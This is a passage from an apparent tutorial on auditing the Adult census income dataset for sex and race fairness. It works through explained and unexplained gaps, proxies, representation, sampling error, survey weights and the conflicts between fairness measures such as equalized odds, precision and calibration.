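Tramèr and colleagues describe the codes as years of education, but they are the Adult dataset's numbered education levels. Code 9 is a high school diploma, and code 12 is an academic associate degree.

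The result for people with degrees surprised them, and it shows that education does not close the gap in Adult. But whether women with degrees are among the most disadvantaged depends on the measure. Their gap in percentage points is one and a half times the overall gap, while their ratio is closer to equality. The evidence for the older group is more consistent because both measures are worse there, although its interval for normalized mutual information (0.053 to 0.144) slightly overlaps the interval for everyone.

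By race, the most affected subgroup was federal employees aged 42 or under who worked at most 55 hours a week. In that group, 9% of Black people and 37% of white people had incomes above $50,000. The 9% is 6 people out of 68, so the subgroup is worth examining more closely, but the estimate of the gap is not reliable.

### Explained and unexplained differences

An auditor may want to know how much of a gap a legitimate factor accounts for. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, in *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (2011), objected that earlier methods tried to remove all of the difference between groups, although another attribute, such as education level, may explain part of it. Their method begins with an explanatory feature whose values are $e$. For each value they take the plain average of the men's and the women's base rates:

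$$P^*(e) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[P(Y=1 \mid \text{men}, e) + P(Y=1 \mid \text{women}, e)\right]$$

This stands for the rate that both sexes would have without discrimination. The explained part of the gap is the difference that would remain if everyone had that rate:

$$D_{\text{expl}} = \sum_e P^*(e)\left[P(e \mid \text{men}) - P(e \mid \text{women})\right]$$

The rest of the gap is unexplained and is treated as discrimination. The plain average matters because a pooled rate would be weighted toward whichever sex has more people with that value.

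Computed from the relationship table in the training file, $P^*$ is 46.2% for husbands and wives and 6.7% for everyone else. The explained part is $(0.605 - 0.146) \times (0.462 - 0.067)$, or about 18 of the 19.6 points, leaving about 1.5 unexplained.

How much of the association between sex and income counts as explained depends on which feature the auditor holds fixed, and that feature may itself result from discrimination. If employers steer women into lower-paid occupations, an auditor who holds occupation fixed will classify the effect of the steering as explained. Le Quy and colleagues found that both education and weekly hours depend on sex in the Adult dataset, so holding either fixed could hide discrimination in the same way.

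Marital status can be interpreted in very different ways. In *Causal Discrimination Discovery Through Propensity Score Analysis* (2016), Qureshi, Kamiran and colleagues compared each woman in Adult with similar people, weighting the men by how closely their features resembled those of women. By this measure, married women were favored by 1.2% and other women were disadvantaged by 20.2%. They argued that marital status should not affect income and that this contrast could serve as evidence of discrimination in court.

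Salimi and colleagues saw the same pattern as a reason not to use Adult to study discrimination, and the label probably records joint income, which supports their view. The 20.2% is far above the 3.9-point gap in the simple table. Some of the excess may come from the substitute rate that Qureshi and colleagues had to use for women with no men among their nearest neighbors.

Defenders of conditioning reply that some differences are legitimate and that the law already recognizes this. *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) cites the US Equal Pay Act, which permits pay differences due to merit or seniority, and *Griggs v. Duke Power*, in which the Supreme Court rejected an employer's aptitude tests because they were unrelated to the job. On this view, lawyers and experts in the field decide which features count as explanations, and the statistician only applies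 their decision. Tramèr and colleagues likewise leave the question to context and policy.

This only partly answers the objection, because someone still has to justify each feature. Dutta and colleagues also show that statistics have limits even when everyone agrees on the features. They imagine an advertisement for a programming job that reaches only skilled men and unskilled women. If half of each sex is skilled, men and women see the advertisement equally often, so the mutual information between sex and seeing it is zero, yet no skilled woman sees it. Conditioning on skill would expose the problem here, but in another of their examples, conditioning indicates unfairness even though sex has no causal influence on the decision.

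They prove that no measure calculated from the data alone can satisfy all six of the properties they consider desirable. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) argues more generally that criteria of this kind cannot settle questions of fairness conclusively. Causal methods, such as the one in *Causal Modeling-Based Discrimination Discovery and Removal* (Zhang, Wu and Wu), go further by starting from a diagram of which features influence which, so their results depend on how accurate the diagram is.

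It is sensible to report the raw gap first, then any adjusted gap, along with the features held fixed and the reason for fixing each one. For Adult, the adjusted gaps are weak evidence about discrimination. They are more useful for showing which columns link sex to the label, since a classifier can use those columns too.

### Proxies and the missing sex column

A proxy is a feature, or a combination of features, that can predict the protected attribute. In Adult, the relationship column is an obvious proxy for sex. Its value is "Husband" or "Wife" in 22,047 of the 48,842 rows, so it nearly determines sex for 45% of the people. Qureshi and colleagues left the column out of their analysis for this reason.

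To measure all the proxies together, an auditor removes the sex column, trains a classifier to predict sex from the remaining columns, and tests it on new rows. Accuracy is a poor measure here because always predicting "man" is correct for two-thirds of the rows in Adult. The usual choice is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen woman a higher score for being a woman than it gives a randomly chosen man. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means perfect separation.

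In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon and colleagues trained logistic regressions in this way on ten random splits of each dataset. The mean AUC was 0.93 for sex in Adult. It was 0.68 for race, split into white and all others, in an employment prediction task based on the American Community Survey. These figures show that proxy strength varies a great deal, so an auditor has to measure it for each attribute and dataset. They do not show that the newer survey has weaker proxies in general, because one figure concerns sex and the other race.

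Deleting the sex column therefore has little effect. The labels stay the same, so the women in the data still have a base rate of 10.9%. A classifier can also recover most of the information about sex from marital status, relationship, occupation and hours. Besse and colleagues deleted the column and tested logistic regression, a decision tree and gradient boosting, and the ratio of selection rates and the accuracy hardly changed for any of them.

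A strong proxy for sex can make a classifier's predictions unfair only if it also helps predict income, alone or in combination with other columns. Deleting every column related to sex is rarely a solution. Le Quy and colleagues warn that this could drastically reduce the usefulness of the data, since many of those columns also predict income in Adult.

### Whether the labels are wrong

None of these measures can show whether the labels are correct. Suppose the survey had wrongly recorded one in five high-earning women as earning $50,000 or less. Women's true base rate would then be 13.7%, and the true gap 16.7 points, but the four counts in Adult and every measure calculated from them would be the same. Those counts are also consistent with every label being right and the whole gap reflecting real differences in income.

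Ceccon and colleagues propose a way to look for label bias without outside data. They train a classifier and compare how well it ranks people with positive labels above people with negative labels within each group, on the assumption that wrong labels make the disadvantaged group harder to rank. Their measure rose on nearly all their datasets when they deliberately corrupted labels, though barely on COMPAS. It has no threshold for when a value is too high, and they concede that it may be impossible to tell biased data from accurate data about groups that really differ.

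To check the labels, an auditor has to compare them with a second record of the same people's incomes. For Adult, the March 1994 survey file comes closest, because it has total personal income in dollars. If the label is supposed to measure a woman's own income, it is wrong when it is negative and her income is above $50,000, or when it is positive and her income is lower. Both labels could still be correct if they are supposed to measure adjusted gross income, so the auditor has to decide what the label should measure before counting errors.

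## Measuring how each group is represented

An auditor can measure a difference in base rates from the dataset alone, but whether women's 33.2% share of Adult is too small depends on the population it is compared with.

### Choosing the reference population

Official figures for 1994 come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population 16 years and over*, which leaves out members of the armed forces and people in institutions such as prisons.

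| Reference population, 1994 | Women | Everyone | Women's share | Adult's 33.2% relative to this share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People aged 16 and over | 102.5 million | 196.8 million | 52.1% | 0.64 |
| Labor force | 60.2 million | 131.1 million | 46.0% | 0.72 |
| People with jobs | 56.6 million | 123.1 million | 46.0% | 0.72 |

The workforce is a better benchmark for Adult than the general population, because Adult's hours condition deliberately excludes people without paid work. Women's share of Adult is about 13 percentage points below their 46% share of the workforce. With 32,650 men in the data, matching that share would require about 27,800 women, 11,600 more than Adult has. Most of the missing women are probably wives, whom the income filter seems to have removed. Only 14% of the women in Adult are wives, whereas 55% of the women in the 1994 labor force were married, according to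 the U.S. Census Bureau's *Statistical Abstract of the United States* (2003).

Someone auditing a real lender would use a different reference population. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) defines the target population as the people the model will judge, such as loan applicants in the lender's area. If 30% of a bank's applicants are women, the share of women in Adult is slightly too high for that bank. The applicant pool is not neutral either, because women who expect a refusal may not apply. When the sample and the target population differ, Singh and colleagues recommend stating the results for the population that was sampled. For Adult, that means the people who met Becker's four conditions in 1994.

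### Competing meanings of "representative"

Even with an agreed reference population, people mean different things by a representative sample. In a 1979 review, the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller found six uses of the term. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) reduces these to three concepts that an auditor can measure. A sample is a *reflection* if its proportions match the population's. It has *coverage* if it includes every relevant kind of person, in any proportions. It consists of *representatives* if each record is a typical member of some group, such as a person close to the group's average.

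Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard also checked 108 papers that introduced datasets at a leading machine learning conference in 2021. About 61% appealed to coverage and 14% to matching proportions, while ten papers claimed representativeness without justification.

They then compared reflection with coverage on ACSIncome records from California, using linear regression to predict the logarithm of income. Each training sample had 31,306 people. One kind of sample matched the state's mix of age, sex and race. Another overrepresented people with few similar neighbors in the data, which covered unusual cases better.

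The coverage sample had about 5% higher squared error on Californians, but it reduced the gap between the predicted incomes of white and Native American people by about a third, from 0.240 to 0.164 on a scale where 0 means no gap. It also predicted better in 41 of the 50 other places tested (49 states and Puerto Rico). The extra Native American records may not have caused the smaller gap, because the method picked unusual people of every race. Still, the experiment shows that a sample can be good by one meaning of "representative" and worse by another.

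### Share, ratio, difference and count

In the formulas below, $n_w$ and $n_m$ are the numbers of women and men, and $s_g$ is the share of group $g$.

| Measure | Formula | Adult, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Share | $\frac{n_w}{n_w+n_m}$ | 33.2% |
| Ratio | $\frac{n_w}{n_m}$ | 0.50 |
| Representation difference | $\frac{n_m-n_w}{n_m+n_w}$ | 0.34 |
| Entropy | $-\sum_g s_g \ln s_g$ | 0.64 |
| Count | $n_w$ | 16,192 |

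The first three measures express the same fact in different ways. A representation difference of 0 means that the groups are equal in size, which is not necessarily the right target. The difference was 0.08 for the 1994 workforce. For all adults it was −0.04, because women were the majority.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard use entropy to measure coverage of categories. It is useful when there are more than two groups, but it can be hard to interpret. For sex in the Adult dataset, entropy is 0.64, close to the two-group maximum of 0.69, so the dataset looks nearly balanced even though men outnumber women two to one. For the five race categories, entropy is 0.54 out of a maximum of 1.61, counting only rows with no missing values.

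The number of women matters separately from their share because the uncertainty in any estimate about women shrinks with the square root of that number, however many men there are. Deleting 16,458 men at random from Adult would raise women's share to exactly half but give a model no more women to learn from. At Adult's base rate, a balanced sample of 1,000 people would include only about 55 high-earning women, compared with 1,769 in Adult. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon and colleagues describe representativeness as a dataset's ability to support an accurate model for a target population. By that standard, a third of a large dataset may be enough to represent women well.

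The share still affects learning, because a model that fits both groups with a single rule tends to favor the larger one. An auditor should therefore report both the share and the count.

### The smallest cells

The number of high-earning women matters more than the total number of women. They are the model's only examples of high-earning women, and the true positive rate for women is calculated only from them.

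| | Above $50,000 | $50,000 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 3.6% of rows | 29.5% of rows |
| Men | 20.3% of rows | 46.5% of rows |

The data includes many low-earning women, so an auditor can estimate the women's false positive rate precisely. Equal opportunity depends on the women's true positive rate, which is harder to estimate because the data includes few high-earning women.

Adding race makes the cells much smaller. The counts below come from *Bias Mitigation Framework for Intersectional Subgroups in Neural Networks* (2022) and cover the 45,222 complete rows. The last column shows one third of the number of high-earning women in each group, which is roughly how many a random test set of the usual size would contain.

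| Race | Women | Women above $50,000 | Men above $50,000 | High-earning women expected in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11,883 | 1,455 | 8,752 | 485 |
| Black | 2,084 | 126 | 408 | 42 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 436 | 65 | 304 | 22 |
| American Indian or Eskimo | 166 | 14 | 39 | 5 |
| Other | 126 | 9 | 36 | 3 |

Black women make up 4.6% of these rows, but high-earning Black women make up only about 0.28%. If the women were also divided into three age bands, the "Other" race category would have an average of three high-earning women per band.

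Deleting incomplete rows makes the shortage of women slightly worse. It removes 9.2% of the women, including 100 of the 1,769 high earners, and 6.5% of the men. It also changes the age mix. In *Quantitative methods in finance*, Vansteenberghe (2026) found that 26% of the people in the training file with no occupation listed were 21 or younger and 25% were 62 or older, compared with 10% and 6% of everyone in the file. Keeping these rows and treating "missing" as its own category avoids the problem.

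Researchers often merge the smallest groups. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (2024) combines American Indians with "Other" because there are so few of them. The merged group still has only 23 high-earning women, and any rate calculated for them describes neither original group. Barach's single non-white group contains 14.5% of the rows, enough for stable estimates, but it combines Black women, 6.0% of whom have the positive label, with Asian and Pacific Islander women, 14.9% of whom do.

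### The sampling error of fairness measures

Adult's standard test file has about 590 women with incomes above $50,000, and a classifier's true positive rate for women is measured on this group. *A Burden Shared is a Burden Halved* (2021) reports that the training file has 10,771 women, of whom 1,179 are above $50,000. The whole dataset has 1,769 women above $50,000, which leaves 590 for the test file. A recount from the files can go wrong because the labels in the test file end with a period (">50K." instead of ">50K"). Vansteenberghe warns that a program looking for exactly ">50K" finds no positive cases and gives no error message.

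If a classifier finds half of the 590 women, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{590}} = 0.040$$

or four percentage points either way. The next table assumes that the invented classifier from the opening section had the same rates on the standard test file.

| Measure | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 7.5% ± 0.7 | 26.5% ± 0.8 | 19.0 ± 1.1 points |
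| True positive rate | 50.0% ± 4.0 | 65.0% ± 1.6 | 15.0 ± 4.4 points |
| False positive rate | 2.2% ± 0.4 | 10.0% ± 0.7 | 7.8 ± 0.8 points |

The gap in true positive rates is four times as uncertain as the gap in selection rates, and nearly all of the extra uncertainty comes from the estimate for women. Two classifiers whose equal opportunity gaps differ by two or three points on Adult may therefore be equally fair. Halving the margin of error for women would require four times as many high-earning women, or a test set of about 65,000 rows with Adult's proportions.

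Singh and colleagues give a formula for planning a test set in advance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of size $\tau$ at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\tau^2}\left(\frac{\sigma_w^2}{s_w} + \frac{\sigma_m^2}{s_m}\right)$$

records, where $s_w$ and $s_m$ are the shares of women and men in the test set. For selection rates, $\sigma^2$ is $r(1-r)$, where $r$ is the group's selection rate. For true positive rates it is $\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})$ divided by the group's base rate, so a low base rate inflates it.

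At the invented classifier's rates, the 16,281 rows of the standard test set are enough to reliably detect a gap of about 1.6 points in selection rates, but only a gap of about 6 points in true positive rates. For an income model trained on the American Community Survey, Singh and colleagues found that auditing true positive rates takes about 1.6 times as many records as auditing demographic parity. This multiple can be much larger when positive labels are rare. For the invented classifier and Adult's mix of women and men, the multiple is about 16 for gaps of the same size.

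The formula also gives the most efficient mix of groups, in which each group's share is proportional to its $\sigma$. For the invented classifier, the best test set would be about 63% women for true positive rates and about 37% women for selection rates. Neither figure matches the workforce or an even split, so a good test set for detecting unfairness need not be representative in the sense of reflection.

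### When a group is too small to judge

The margin-of-error formula is unreliable for very small cells. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, use it for demographic parity only if at least 30 people in the group and 30 people outside it get each prediction, positive and negative. Applying their rule to true positive rates would exclude Black women in Adult, because a classifier that finds half of the group's roughly 42 high earners would have only about 21 found and 21 missed.

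Below 30 they switch to a Bayesian method. It starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely, updates that assumption with the observed counts, and gives a range that contains the true rate with 95% probability. For example, if a classifier correctly identified two of the three high-earning women in the "Other" category, the method would put their true positive rate between 19% and 93%.

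Some groups are too small for any result to show a disadvantage. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a classifier predicts negative for 90% of people, a group needs at least 35 members, all with negative predictions, before a test can detect one. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) defines the "resolution limit" as the point where the uncertainty exceeds the disparity being measured, and proposes counting only the part of a gap beyond the margin of error. The invented classifier's 15-point gap in true positive rates would then count as 10.6 points.

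Scoring a gap as zero unless it is statistically significant keeps auditors from raising alarms about noise and stops a training method from sacrificing accuracy to remove gaps that may not exist. But a score of zero can then mean either that a group is treated equally or that it has too few records to tell. An auditor who reports only significant gaps would therefore find the least unfairness in the smallest groups.

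An audit can set minimum sample sizes to avoid judging groups from too little data. In an audit of employment predictions on the American Community Survey, *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) includes a state only if every year of data has at least 500 usable records and at least 100 from each group. A minimum of 100 would exclude American Indian women and "Other" women from an audit on Adult's test set. It would include Asian and Pacific Islander women, but only about 22 of them have the positive label, so an audit of true positive rates also needs a minimum number of high earners. For a group below the minimum, an audit should report the count and "too few to judge". Pooling several years of survey data is a better way to enlarge the sample than merging unrelated groups.

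### Survey weights

The fnlwgt column indicates how many people each row represents. The weights appear to be in hundredths of a person, since those in the training file add up to about 6.2 billion, far more than the population of the United States. If so, the state clerk in the first row, with a weight of 77,516, represents about 775 people.

According to the notes reproduced in Hugging Face's *Adult Census Income Dataset*, Census Bureau staff adjust the weights until the weighted totals agree with independent population estimates. They use one set of estimates for each state, another by Hispanic origin, age and sex, and a third by race, age and sex, and they go through all three sets six times. The survey is made up of 51 separate state samples, so similar people can be expected to have similar weights only if they live in the same state, which Adult does not record.

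A weight describes the survey's design, not the person. A loan applicant doesn't have one, so a model that uses the column could not run on real applicants. Vansteenberghe found a correlation of only −0.01 between the weight and the label. Some researchers use the weight as a feature anyway. For example, *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* scales it to lie between 0 and 1.

Weighting hardly changes the overall base rate. In the training file, 24.1% of people are above $50,000 without weights and 23.9% with them. To get the weighted share of women, an auditor adds up the women's weights and divides by the sum of all weights. The average weight in the training file is 185,746 for women and 191,771 for men, so the calculation is

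$$\frac{10{,}771 \times 185{,}746}{10{,}771 \times 185{,}746 + 21{,}790 \times 191{,}771} = 32.4\%$$

compared with 33.1% unweighted. Weighting moves the share slightly further from the workforce's 46%. It cannot repair the imbalance, because the Bureau designed the weights for the complete survey, and the women whom the filter removed took their weights with them.

The weights help show who is missing. Scaled up from the training file to the whole dataset, they represent about 63 million men and 30 million women. Official figures for 1994 count 66 million employed men and 57 million employed women, so Adult's totals are about 94% of the official figure for men and 53% for women. The comparison is approximate because the official figures are averages over the year, while Adult includes people who worked at any time in the preceding year.

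Weights can also change a fairness measurement without changing any prediction, so *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* calculates its rates on census data with and without them. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) tests whether running a model with different numerical settings changes the verdict of a fairness audit. On two tasks from the American Community Survey, the settings changed three verdicts when every record counted equally and four when person weights were applied.

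Unweighted rates describe the records in the test set, and weighted rates describe the population those records represent. Unweighted rates are the better default for Adult because its weighted population is missing nearly half of the employed women. An auditor can still compute the weighted rates as a check, and should look more closely if weighting changes the gaps between groups by more than the margin of error.

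## How unequal base rates produce unfair predictions

Suppose a lender trains a classifier on Adult that approves the same share of high earners among women and men, and wrongly approves the same share of low earners. It satisfies equalized odds, yet it approves men at about twice the rate of women. The entire difference comes from the base rates, since 10.9% of women and 30.4% of men are high earners. The number of women in the data has no effect, because each rate is calculated within one group.

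### From base rates to selection rates

A group's positive predictions come partly from its high earners and partly from its low earners. If $p_g$ is the base rate of group $g$, its selection rate is

$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = g) = p_g\,\text{TPR} + (1-p_g)\,\text{FPR} = \text{FPR} + p_g(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Under equalized odds both are the same for women and men. Subtracting the women's selection rate from the men's then leaves

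$$\text{selection-rate gap} = (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})(p_m - p_w)$$

The table applies this to 1,000 women and 1,000 men with Adult's base rates, a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 5%. The percentages come from unrounded counts.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| People above $50,000 | 109 | 304 |
| True positives | 66 | 182 |
| False positives | 45 | 35 |
| Selection rate | 11.0% | 21.7% |
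| Precision | 60% | 84% |

The gap in selection rates is 10.7 points, about 55% of the 19.5-point gap in base rates. The disparate impact ratio is 0.51, far below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

Under equalized odds, the gap in selection rates widens as the classifier improves. With perfect predictions, TPR − FPR is 1 and the selection rates differ by 19.5 points, the full base-rate gap. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) proves that the selection-rate gap can never exceed the base-rate gap under equalized odds.

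An auditor can use the identity to split an observed gap in selection rates into a part due to base rates and a part due to error rates. The invented classifier from the opening section selected 26.5% of men and 7.5% of women. If women had the men's true and false positive rates (65% and 10%), the classifier would select about 16% of them. The difference in base rates therefore accounts for about 10.5 of the 19 percentage points, and the difference in error rates accounts for the other 8.5. The base rates may also have caused the difference in error rates by affecting the choice of threshold.

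### Why the fairness measures conflict

Demographic parity requires the groups to have equal selection rates. Under equalized odds, that happens only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. In the second case, high earners are no more likely than low earners to get a positive prediction, so the predictions are no more useful to a lender than random selection.

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) illustrates the effect of unequal base rates with a hypothetical bank that screens mortgage applicants. A third of its 6,000 experienced workers would repay on time, compared with a tenth of its 2,000 younger workers. If the true positive rate is 70% and the false positive rate is 30% in both groups, the bank selects 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the younger ones. The bank could select 30% of each group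 and keep the true positive rate at 70%, but the false positive rate would then have to be 10% for experienced workers and 26% for younger ones.

Precision is in a similar conflict with equalized odds. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an equation that links precision, the base rate and the two error rates. In terms of odds, it becomes

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{p_g}{1-p_g} \times \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}$$

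In the table above, the true positive rate is 12 times the false positive rate for both sexes. The odds of being a high earner are 0.44 for men and 0.12 for women, so the odds that a positive prediction is correct are 5.2 for men and 1.5 for women. To raise women's precision to 84% without identifying fewer high-earning women, the lender would have to cut women's false positive rate from 5% to 1.4%, which would widen the selection-rate gap between the sexes from 10.7 to 13.9 points.

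Chouldechova sought to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating was correct equally often for both groups. Both findings were accurate. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a score with equal precision for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

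When base rates differ, the measures are compatible only in these cases:

| Required together | Possible only if |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity and equalized odds | TPR equals FPR, so predictions are unrelated to the label |
| Equalized odds and equal precision | There are no false positives, or no true positives |
| Demographic parity and equal precision | The true positive rates differ in inverse proportion to the base rates |
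| All three | Never |

When base rates differ, a classifier can satisfy both equalized odds and equal precision without predicting perfectly, although perfect prediction is often given as the only exception. For example, a classifier that finds 60% of the high earners of each sex and makes no false positives has 100% precision for both. The criteria can also both hold when there are no true positives, but this has no practical use because every positive prediction would be wrong.

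The third combination, equal selection rates with equal precision, is possible but strange. On Adult, the true positive rate for women would have to be 2.8 times the rate for men. No classifier can satisfy all three measures. Equal selection rates and equalized odds together force the true positive rate to equal the false positive rate, so precision in each group equals that group's base rate, and the base rates differ. (A classifier that never predicts positive has no precision to compare.) Even perfect prediction leaves a 19.5-point gap in selection rates.

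### What demographic parity costs

A lender can still impose demographic parity, and Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a minimum for the errors that result. Their argument starts with one group. If a classifier selects 200 of 1,000 women, and only 109 of them are high earners, then at least 91 of the selections are wrong. In general, a group's error rate is at least the distance between its selection rate $q$ and its base rate. Under parity, $q$ is the same for both groups, so

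$$\text{error}_w + \text{error}_m \ge |q - p_w| + |p_m - q| \ge p_m - p_w$$

On Adult, if the two groups have equal selection rates, their error rates must add up to at least 19.5 percentage points, so at least one group has an error rate of 9.7% or more. If the selection rates differ slightly, the minimum sum falls by the difference.

Group sizes do not enter this bound, but they affect which group the errors fall on. Starting from perfect predictions on Adult, the way to reach demographic parity with the fewest errors is to raise the women's selection rate to the men's 30.4%. This would make 6.5% of all predictions wrong, and all the errors would be false approvals of women. If men were the smaller group, refusing loans to some high-earning men would produce the fewest errors. An algorithm that minimizes overall error under a parity constraint tends to concentrate the errors in the smaller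 group.

Zhao and Gordon also measured the loss of accuracy on Adult. They trained one neural network to predict income and a second to predict each person's sex from the first network's internal features. They penalized the first network when its features made sex easy to predict. The table shows the results as they increased the weight of this penalty.

| Weight on the penalty | Selection-rate gap | Sum of the two error rates | Overall error |
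|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 points | 27.5% | 15.7% |
| 1 | 11.3 points | 28.6% | 16.2% |
| 5 | 3.2 points | 29.5% | 16.6% |
| 50 | 2.8 points | 36.0% | 20.1% |

The error rates already added up to more than the theoretical lower bound before any correction, because income is hard to predict from these columns. Removing most of the selection-rate gap raised their sum by two points, and removing the last 0.4 points of the gap raised it by another 6.5. The bound rules out combining parity with near-perfect accuracy, but it is little help in predicting how much a partial correction will increase an ordinary classifier's errors.

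### One threshold for everyone

The examples with equalized odds assumed that women and men have the same error rates. Ordinary training rarely produces equal error rates, even when the scores are accurate and the lender treats applicants with the same score alike.

A score is calibrated within groups if it matches the share of high earners among both the women and the men who receive it. For example, 70% of the women and 70% of the men with a score of 0.7 are high earners. The invented scores below meet this condition, with groups of equal size and base rates close to those in the Adult dataset.

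| Score | Women | Women above $50,000 | Men | Men above $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 30 | 27 | 130 | 117 |
| 0.70 | 30 | 21 | 130 | 91 |
| 0.30 | 60 | 18 | 220 | 66 |
| 0.05 | 880 | 44 | 520 | 26 |
| Total | 1,000 | 110 | 1,000 | 300 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier finds 208 of the 300 high-earning men (69%) and 48 of the 110 high-earning women (44%). Precision is 80% for both. Recall differs because most women have low scores, and some people with a score of only 0.05 are high earners. Of the high-earning women, 40% have that score, compared with 9% of the high-earning men. The recorded features of these high earners resemble those of low earners, so any common threshold above 0.05 will miss them.

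Lowering the threshold to 0.2 for women only would raise their true positive rate to 60% but reduce their precision from 80% to 55%.

The groups have equal precision here only by coincidence. Chouldechova points out that calibrated scores can still give unequal precision at a threshold, because the groups may have different mixes of scores above it. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), two groups have base rates of 50% and 30%, and the threshold is 0.5. Precision is 73.1% for the first group and 68.5% for the second, and the classifier misses 28.2% of the positives in the first group and 52.6% in the second.

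A single threshold does not always miss more high earners in the group with the lower base rate. The pattern could reverse if the columns predicted women's incomes much better than men's. But *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that some imbalance is certain. It considers three conditions: calibration within groups, the same average score for the high earners of both groups, and the same average score for the low earners of both groups.

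The reason fits in a few lines. Let $x$ be the average score of high earners and $y$ the average score of low earners, each the same for both sexes. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate:

$$p_g\,x + (1-p_g)\,y = p_g \quad\text{or}\quad y = p_g(1 - x + y)$$

Since $x$ and $y$ are the same for both groups and $p_g$ is not, the equation can hold for both groups only if the bracket is zero. Then $y = 0$ and $x = 1$, which is perfect prediction. So the three conditions are compatible in exactly two cases, perfect prediction and equal base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version: scores that nearly meet all three conditions must come from data that nearly fit one of the two cases.

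The calibration equation also implies that, unless the scores are perfect, high earners, low earners or both in the group with the lower base rate have a lower average score than their counterparts in the other group. In the invented table, both do. High-earning women average 0.42 and high-earning men 0.63, while low-earning women average 0.07 and low-earning men 0.16.

Successful training normally produces these gaps. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018) shows that, under reasonable conditions, training a model only for accuracy brings its scores close to calibration within groups. It also proves that the scores violate equalized odds and demographic parity more strongly as they approach the best possible scores.

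### Why accuracy is higher for women

Ding and colleagues trained a logistic regression on Adult that was 85% accurate overall, 92.7% accurate on women and 91.4% accurate on Black people. The overall figure and the figure for women imply an accuracy of about 81% on men.

Base rates can produce such a difference even when both sexes have the same error rates. A group's error rate is $p_g\,\text{FNR} + (1-p_g)\,\text{FPR}$, where FNR is the false negative rate, the share of high earners whom the classifier misses. Zhao and colleagues showed that under equalized odds the difference between the groups' error rates is

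$$(p_m - p_w) \times |\text{FPR} - \text{FNR}|$$

A classifier with a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 5% misclassifies 40% of high earners and 5% of low earners, whether they are men or women. Its accuracy is still higher for women (91.2%) than for men (84.4%), because a smaller share of women are high earners.

Accuracy mostly reflects how many easy cases a group has. Compared with predicting "$50,000 or less" for everybody, the logistic regression improves accuracy by less than four percentage points for women and about 12 for men. A lender that refused every woman would be more accurate on women than the regression is on men, but it would deny loans to every high-earning woman.

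Equalizing accuracy across groups is not a good remedy either. Zhao and colleagues compared several fair training methods on Adult, and nearly all left a gap of about 12 points between the groups' error rates. Their own method brought the gap close to zero at its strongest setting, but accuracy fell considerably.

*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) proves that this problem arises more generally. If even the best possible rule makes errors on some group, any rule with equal average loss across groups has an overall loss at least as high as that group's unavoidable loss. For example, if every rule misclassified at least 19% of men, equal error rates would mean an overall error rate of at least 19%. A lender could equalize the rates only by making its predictions for women worse.

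### What the 2026 papers add

The impossibility results cover exact equality, but an auditor usually finds gaps of various sizes. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derived an equation for that situation. It applies to any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole:

$$\text{imbalance} + \text{miscalibration} = \text{MSE} \times \left[P(\text{man} \mid Y=1) - P(\text{man} \mid Y=0)\right]$$

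Imbalance is the difference between the average scores of men and women with the same label. Miscalibration is the difference between the shares of high earners among men and women with the same score. Each is a weighted sum, with more weight where both sexes are well represented. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between score and label. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget".

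The equation also works for a plain classifier if the score is the share of high earners among people with the same prediction. For the classifier with rates of 60% and 5%, the MSE on Adult is 0.115. Men make up 84.9% of the high earners and 61.2% of the low earners, so the miscalibration and imbalance terms add up to 0.115 × 0.237, or 0.027. Equalized odds sets imbalance to zero, so miscalibration accounts for all of it. The precision gap contributes 0.007. The other 0.020 comes from the negative predictions, where 15.5% of the men and 4.9% of the women are high earners.

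A correction that leaves the MSE unchanged can therefore only move unfairness between the two terms, and one that makes the predictions less accurate increases their total. Elzayn and Goldin tested this on Adult and three other datasets. Giving the models more features lowered both the error and the total unfairness, while fairness methods from two standard software packages tended to reduce one kind of unfairness and increase another.

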